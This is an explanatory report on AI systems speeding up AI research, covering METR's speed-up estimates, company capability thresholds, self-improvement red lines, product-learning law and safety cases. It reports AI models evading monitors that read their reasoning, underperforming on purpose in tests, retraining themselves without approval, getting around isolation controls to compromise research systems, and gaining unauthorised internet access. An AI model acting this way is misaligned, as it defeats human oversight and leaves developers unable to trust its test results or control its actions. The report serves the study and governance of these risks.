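| Who decides when an update happens? | Anthropic, which decides when to train and release a model |
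| Who tests the result before use? | Anthropic, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Yes, on METR's estimate, though probably not by enough to sustain itself without more people and chips |

Only the last answer differs much from that for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Forecasts after the assessment

The most prominent revision came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. The group had barely changed its forecasts in August 2026 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times put the world five months ahead of the scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

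All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human researchers, and even if those researchers were the best in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

The new forecast depends on METR's numbers, which are uncertain. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.45-fold instead of 1.7-fold. If the acceleration was 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of it, the contribution would be about 1.3-fold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would undermine their main conclusions.

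Mowshowitz reads the assessment as confirmation of what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. He changed his own expectations only slightly and was more surprised that others, including METR, had not expected its findings. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He suggests that the US Congress should obtain the unredacted report.

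Davidson separates two predictions that such forecasts often combine. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did. But he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because the loop could still have r below 1 even if automation arrived quickly.

### Benchmarks, real work and commercial interest

The index mostly covers the kind of tasks AI does best, those with clear goals and answers that software can check. Cunningham and colleagues say the acceleration may be "narrow", speeding up the search for better algorithms but leaving models weak at choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

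*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. Both are used to measure the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A benchmark that exaggerates ability by a constant factor could still measure *progress* correctly, so the size of this gap alone does not undermine METR's 1.9. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If the same were true at Anthropic, the index would exaggerate the acceleration too. But Naam has little data from Anthropic. He blames the company's secrecy for this and calls the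 redactions irresponsible.

Other sceptics point to Anthropic's financial incentives. Investors may like to hear that a company's progress is speeding up. When Anthropic published its June figures on AI-written code, Tom's Hardware noted that they were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani note that METR's assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing for that sale. Anthropic had invited METR in, supplied the data and chosen the redactions.

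That is a good reason to want outside checks, but simple exaggeration does not explain the company's behaviour. In August it publicly leaned towards the lower figure, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

Companies could replace some of this guesswork with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how much computing power went into each new model. They propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone made little difference, more AI labour would soon add little for the same reason.

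## The thresholds and rules that companies and governments have set

Whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed matters for more than forecasts, because the company had set an early warning threshold at about that point. Such a threshold is a developer's promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Several leading developers have made such promises about AI that improves AI. Lawmakers have dealt mostly with how far a product may change after a company sells it. Both developers and lawmakers have done less about self-set goals.

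### Where three companies drew the line on self-improvement

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. The versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from the first half of 2025 also had two levels for AI research.

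| Framework | Lower line | What it requires | Upper line | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
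| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Strong security and a written case that misalignment risks are under control | The model can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Strong security | The model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security |

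OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds measure different things. An AI that made every researcher much more productive but needed new instructions every hour would probably cross OpenAI's threshold. It would not cross Anthropic's, because it could not replace a junior researcher.

Most of the required precautions are security measures that protect the weights and software against theft. This fits the danger Google DeepMind described, that people could misuse such models to obtain or spread other powerful ones. Good security keeps a thief from running the improvement loop, but it does not slow a loop inside the company. Of the six lines in the table, only OpenAI's upper one calls for development to stop.

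Companies can also rewrite these policies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports with detailed arguments about how dangerous its current models are.

### OpenAI's first "High" rating

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), rates Astra High for AI self-improvement. Sol falls below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated none of the company's three new models High.

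*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model at the High level that the company is "deploying externally". OpenAI may therefore have had a model at that level for some time before November, and a model can speed up its developer's research long before customers can use it.

OpenAI based the rating on evaluations specific to the High level and used some further assessments as background. Its other publications roughly indicate how close its agents are to a mid-career engineer. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much the agents worked but not how useful the work was. If an agent's day were worth a third of an engineer's, each researcher would already have had about one engineer's worth of help, but at a tenth, each would have had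 less than a third of that.

The task results from October are also mixed evidence. Agents completed 46% of the delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and a company would be unlikely to keep an engineer who finished fewer than half of such tasks. But agents can work on twenty of them at once, which an engineer can't. Whether the agents together are as useful as one good assistant depends on how much a researcher gains from many cheap attempts, some of which fail.

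OpenAI writes that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models. It also strengthened its internal security against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the models. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that Astra had reached High instead of avoiding the question. He calls the extra monitoring and alignment checks better than nothing, but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most.

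It is hard to tell which of these precautions the self-improvement rating triggered, because both models are also at the Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, had reached that level in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists what followed inside the company:

- encryption and tighter access controls for saved versions of the weights
- monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop it
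- alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it
- a first period of restricted use before wider access for staff

OpenAI also paused noncompliant work until it complied. Models that help with research at OpenAI were therefore already under fairly strict controls, so the High rating may have changed little in practice.

Several of these controls depend on people being able to see what a model is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The predecessor could already underperform on purpose without being detected when testers told it to. A model that did this unprompted might stay below a threshold in every test even if its actual capabilities were above it. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests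 that instructed the model to evade, so it shows that the model can evade monitors but not that it tends to do so without instruction.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, estimated a "very low" catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it.

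Part of the case rested on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse choice of answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Even if all 15 people in a sample answered that a model could not do a researcher's job, as many as 18% of all staff might still think it could. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

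METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that emerged after the original report. Its evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

The second report, published in August, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before. The best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning the newest models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how capable they were. Anthropic therefore lost its clearest measurements as it was approaching the threshold.

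Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. The disagreement about the threshold was small, because Anthropic's private estimate was already close to a twofold speed-up. No available method can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2.03, but under a fixed threshold of two they have different consequences.

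A company can avoid this problem by acting when it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity, tightening its controls after it determined that GPT-6 Astra *might* reach Critical. If Anthropic had applied the same approach to its threshold, the August disagreement would not have mattered, because both sides accepted that the true figure could exceed two.

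Mowshowitz's broader complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report* is that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions. He also points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

### Human approval as a red line

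Scientists outside the companies have proposed the simpler rule that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on this and several other red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, observe that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. AIDE², for example, rewrote its research agent seven times in eight days without human help. Its researchers had approved the experiment, but not the individual rewrites. If approving the experiment is enough, a single approval could start a self-improvement loop that runs indefinitely. But requiring approval for every change would forbid almost all research on automated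 self-improvement, most of which has been harmless so far.

Irregular's coding agent seems to cross the red line on either reading, because it retrained its own model without approval in order to repair an application. The worst result was that the model stopped refusing a request it had refused before, which is far from catastrophic. A red line that covers such a case would catch dangerous self-improvement early, but it would also apply to many ordinary repairs.

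Clymer and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 participants to work out more specific thresholds. They arrived at two, each with two safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching it.

| Threshold | Definition | Safeguards needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most internal research and engineering | Giving up AI agents would cost the laboratory more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems; tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
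| Agents can dramatically accelerate dangerous capabilities | Agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help | The company quickly tells its government about catastrophic risks; security is good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing the software |

The first threshold is unusual because a company can estimate how close it is by asking its staff. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using agents. That is not far below Clymer and colleagues' threshold of half, though the survey worded the question differently.

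The second threshold is further away and much harder to test. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. "Little human help" means help from a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Little computing power" means up to 100 times what a leading developer uses for training. Clymer and colleagues say that AI may never reach this threshold, because rapid improvement through software alone may be impossible.

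They also insist that the thresholds are deadlines for finishing preparations, not triggers for action once a model has reached some level. Most of the safeguards take over two years to prepare, so a company that started on them when it reached the first threshold would be unprotected for two years.

By late 2026 similar ideas had reached American politics and courts. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI. In the same month, nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop five groups of AI developers from building more capable systems. According to EconoTimes's summary of the complaint, they also want the court to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, a restriction close to the Beijing red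 line.

### Products that keep learning after sale

Rules on continuous weight updating require the developer to describe in advance how the product may change, even if no dangerous capability has appeared.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its own later inputs. For example, if a recruitment system ranks graduates of one university higher, employers hire the people it recommends, and the system then learns from who was hired, it would rank those graduates higher still without any new evidence about the candidates.

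Under the other provision, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale and again after any substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

American law has a similar rule for medical devices. Since December 2022 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its guidance, the agency asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes can be automatic or manual.

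Suppose a company sells software that finds 92% of skin cancers in photographs. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every three months on new pictures from hospitals, but to release a new version only if that version still finds at least 92% on a fixed set of held-out images and raises no more false alarms than the original. Small losses cannot accumulate because each version has to match the original, not just the previous version. If the company wanted the software to diagnose eczema as well, it would have to apply again.

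This works because the software has one job and someone can count its mistakes. A general-purpose agent has thousands of uses, and nobody could list in advance everything it might learn from them. A plan for Cursor's Composer might require that its edits stay in the code at least as often as before, but still permit a gradual drop in refusals because nobody had thought to include them. An ordinary coding assistant would not usually be a high-risk system under the European Act or a medical device under American law, so neither rule on learning would apply to Composer.

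Advance plans also mostly target errors and bias. They would help with an autonomous AI threat only indirectly, by keeping a step in which someone compares the changed system with the tested one.

### Lines near self-set goals

None of the frameworks or laws discussed so far uses the appearance of a self-set goal as a threshold. Some have related thresholds based on what a model can do or what harm has already happened.

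Among the companies' frameworks, Google DeepMind's comes closest to setting a threshold for self-set goals. It has levels for "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means the ability to understand one's own situation and work around oversight. A model reaches the first level when the company can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Because the level depends on ability, a model could reach it without having any aims of its own, or could have a persistent aim but not be capable enough to reach it.

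OpenAI treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards and its deliberate underperformance in tests as research categories. It studies and reports on both but has set no High or Critical level for either. Outside organizations did some of the testing of GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute examined alignment and how easily people could monitor the model, and the evaluation company Apollo Research examined deliberate underperformance.

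European rules go a little further for the most capable general-purpose models. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to assess the risk of loss of control and lists a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. But each company decides for itself how much of this risk is acceptable. California's 2026 law requires companies to report certain incidents after they happen, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Beijing statement also has a red line against AI systems that unduly increase their own power and influence, but it does not define how much would be undue.

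This gap is understandable, because it is easier to test whether a model can write a working exploit than to find out why an agent left itself a note about refusing to be subservient. Over-persistence or role-play could explain most of the incidents that OpenAI has reported. A threshold for self-set goals would therefore need a test that distinguishes such goals from over-persistence and role-play. For example, a company could agree to withdraw a model if it pursued the same unassigned result in several settings with different wording, after the task had ended and to the detriment of its new work. The company would also have to decide how many reruns were enough. This rule would be much less tidy than one based on a benchmark score, but companies already have the logs they would need to try it.

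### Twice as fast at what?

Whether a company has crossed a threshold of "twice as fast" depends on what it measures. Kwa (2026) inferred from the amount of code at Anthropic that researchers' output had more than doubled, but notes that others at METR disagree. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that instead asked people to estimate their own gains from AI.

| Measure | Factor | Above a threshold of 2? |
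|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's contributors added per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 | Yes |
| Speed of work, as people in METR's survey reported it | 3 | Yes |
| Output per researcher at Anthropic, as Kwa infers it | More than 2 | Yes |
| Value of work, as people in METR's survey reported it | 1.4 to 2 | At most equal |

Each measure leaves something out. Measuring how much faster people work, for example, misses that they often speed up on tasks that matter less. METR's later estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's models measures progress directly, but it includes the effects of new staff and new chips, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify whether those effects count.

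The baseline is also a problem. Looking back, people in the survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. To answer, they had to imagine doing the same job without AI, which gets harder the longer they have worked with it. OpenAI's framework uses 2024 as its baseline, and many of the company's researchers may never have worked there without capable agents.

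One remedy is to base the threshold on something observable. A company could have some teams work without AI for two weeks, or record how often agents finish a defined kind of project unaided. Neither measures the speed-up of a whole laboratory, but people looking at the same records would be more likely to agree on the result.

### Judging one's own models, and judging them too late

OpenAI rated its own model and Anthropic wrote its own risk report. Both companies had something to lose from a higher rating, which could bring delays, extra costs and political attention. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI. According to Way Into AI, the suit alleges that, by OpenAI's own admission, agents escaped its control in more than 80 tests, and that the public heard about only 27 of them. No court has ruled on these claims yet. Even honest staff make mistakes that an outsider can find, like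 the missing survey answer that METR noticed.

Companies have responded partly by allowing outside review. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its reviews, and METR expected the company to revise the public February report afterwards. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It also wants collective action and government measures to keep the pace of development in line with safety. These are substantial concessions, but companies still choose their reviewers and decide what the public sees.

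Timing is harder to fix. One test for OpenAI's upper threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace "for several months", with four weeks per generation as an example. At that pace, if the company needed three months to be sure, it would have produced three more generations of models before it stopped. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning. But someone would have to recognise superhuman research, and experts already take a long time to judge an agent's attempt at an ordinary paper.

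Clymer and colleagues add that government institutes in 2025 assessed models only before external release, so a rapid advance inside a company could catch them unprepared. The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra was published when the product was released, so anyone who relied on public ratings would have learned of it the same day as customers.

In 2026, incidents often came before risk ratings. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models with reduced safeguards got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and testing, and only afterwards determined that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access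 to the internet.

OpenAI has responded by moving its checks earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument already required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls a safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

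A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that continuing is safe before going ahead. Under a threshold, work continues until someone shows that a model has crossed it, so saturated tests and uncertain estimates favour carrying on. When a safety case is required, the same uncertainty counts against continuing. Whether this happens in practice depends on who reviews the case and whether they can reject it.
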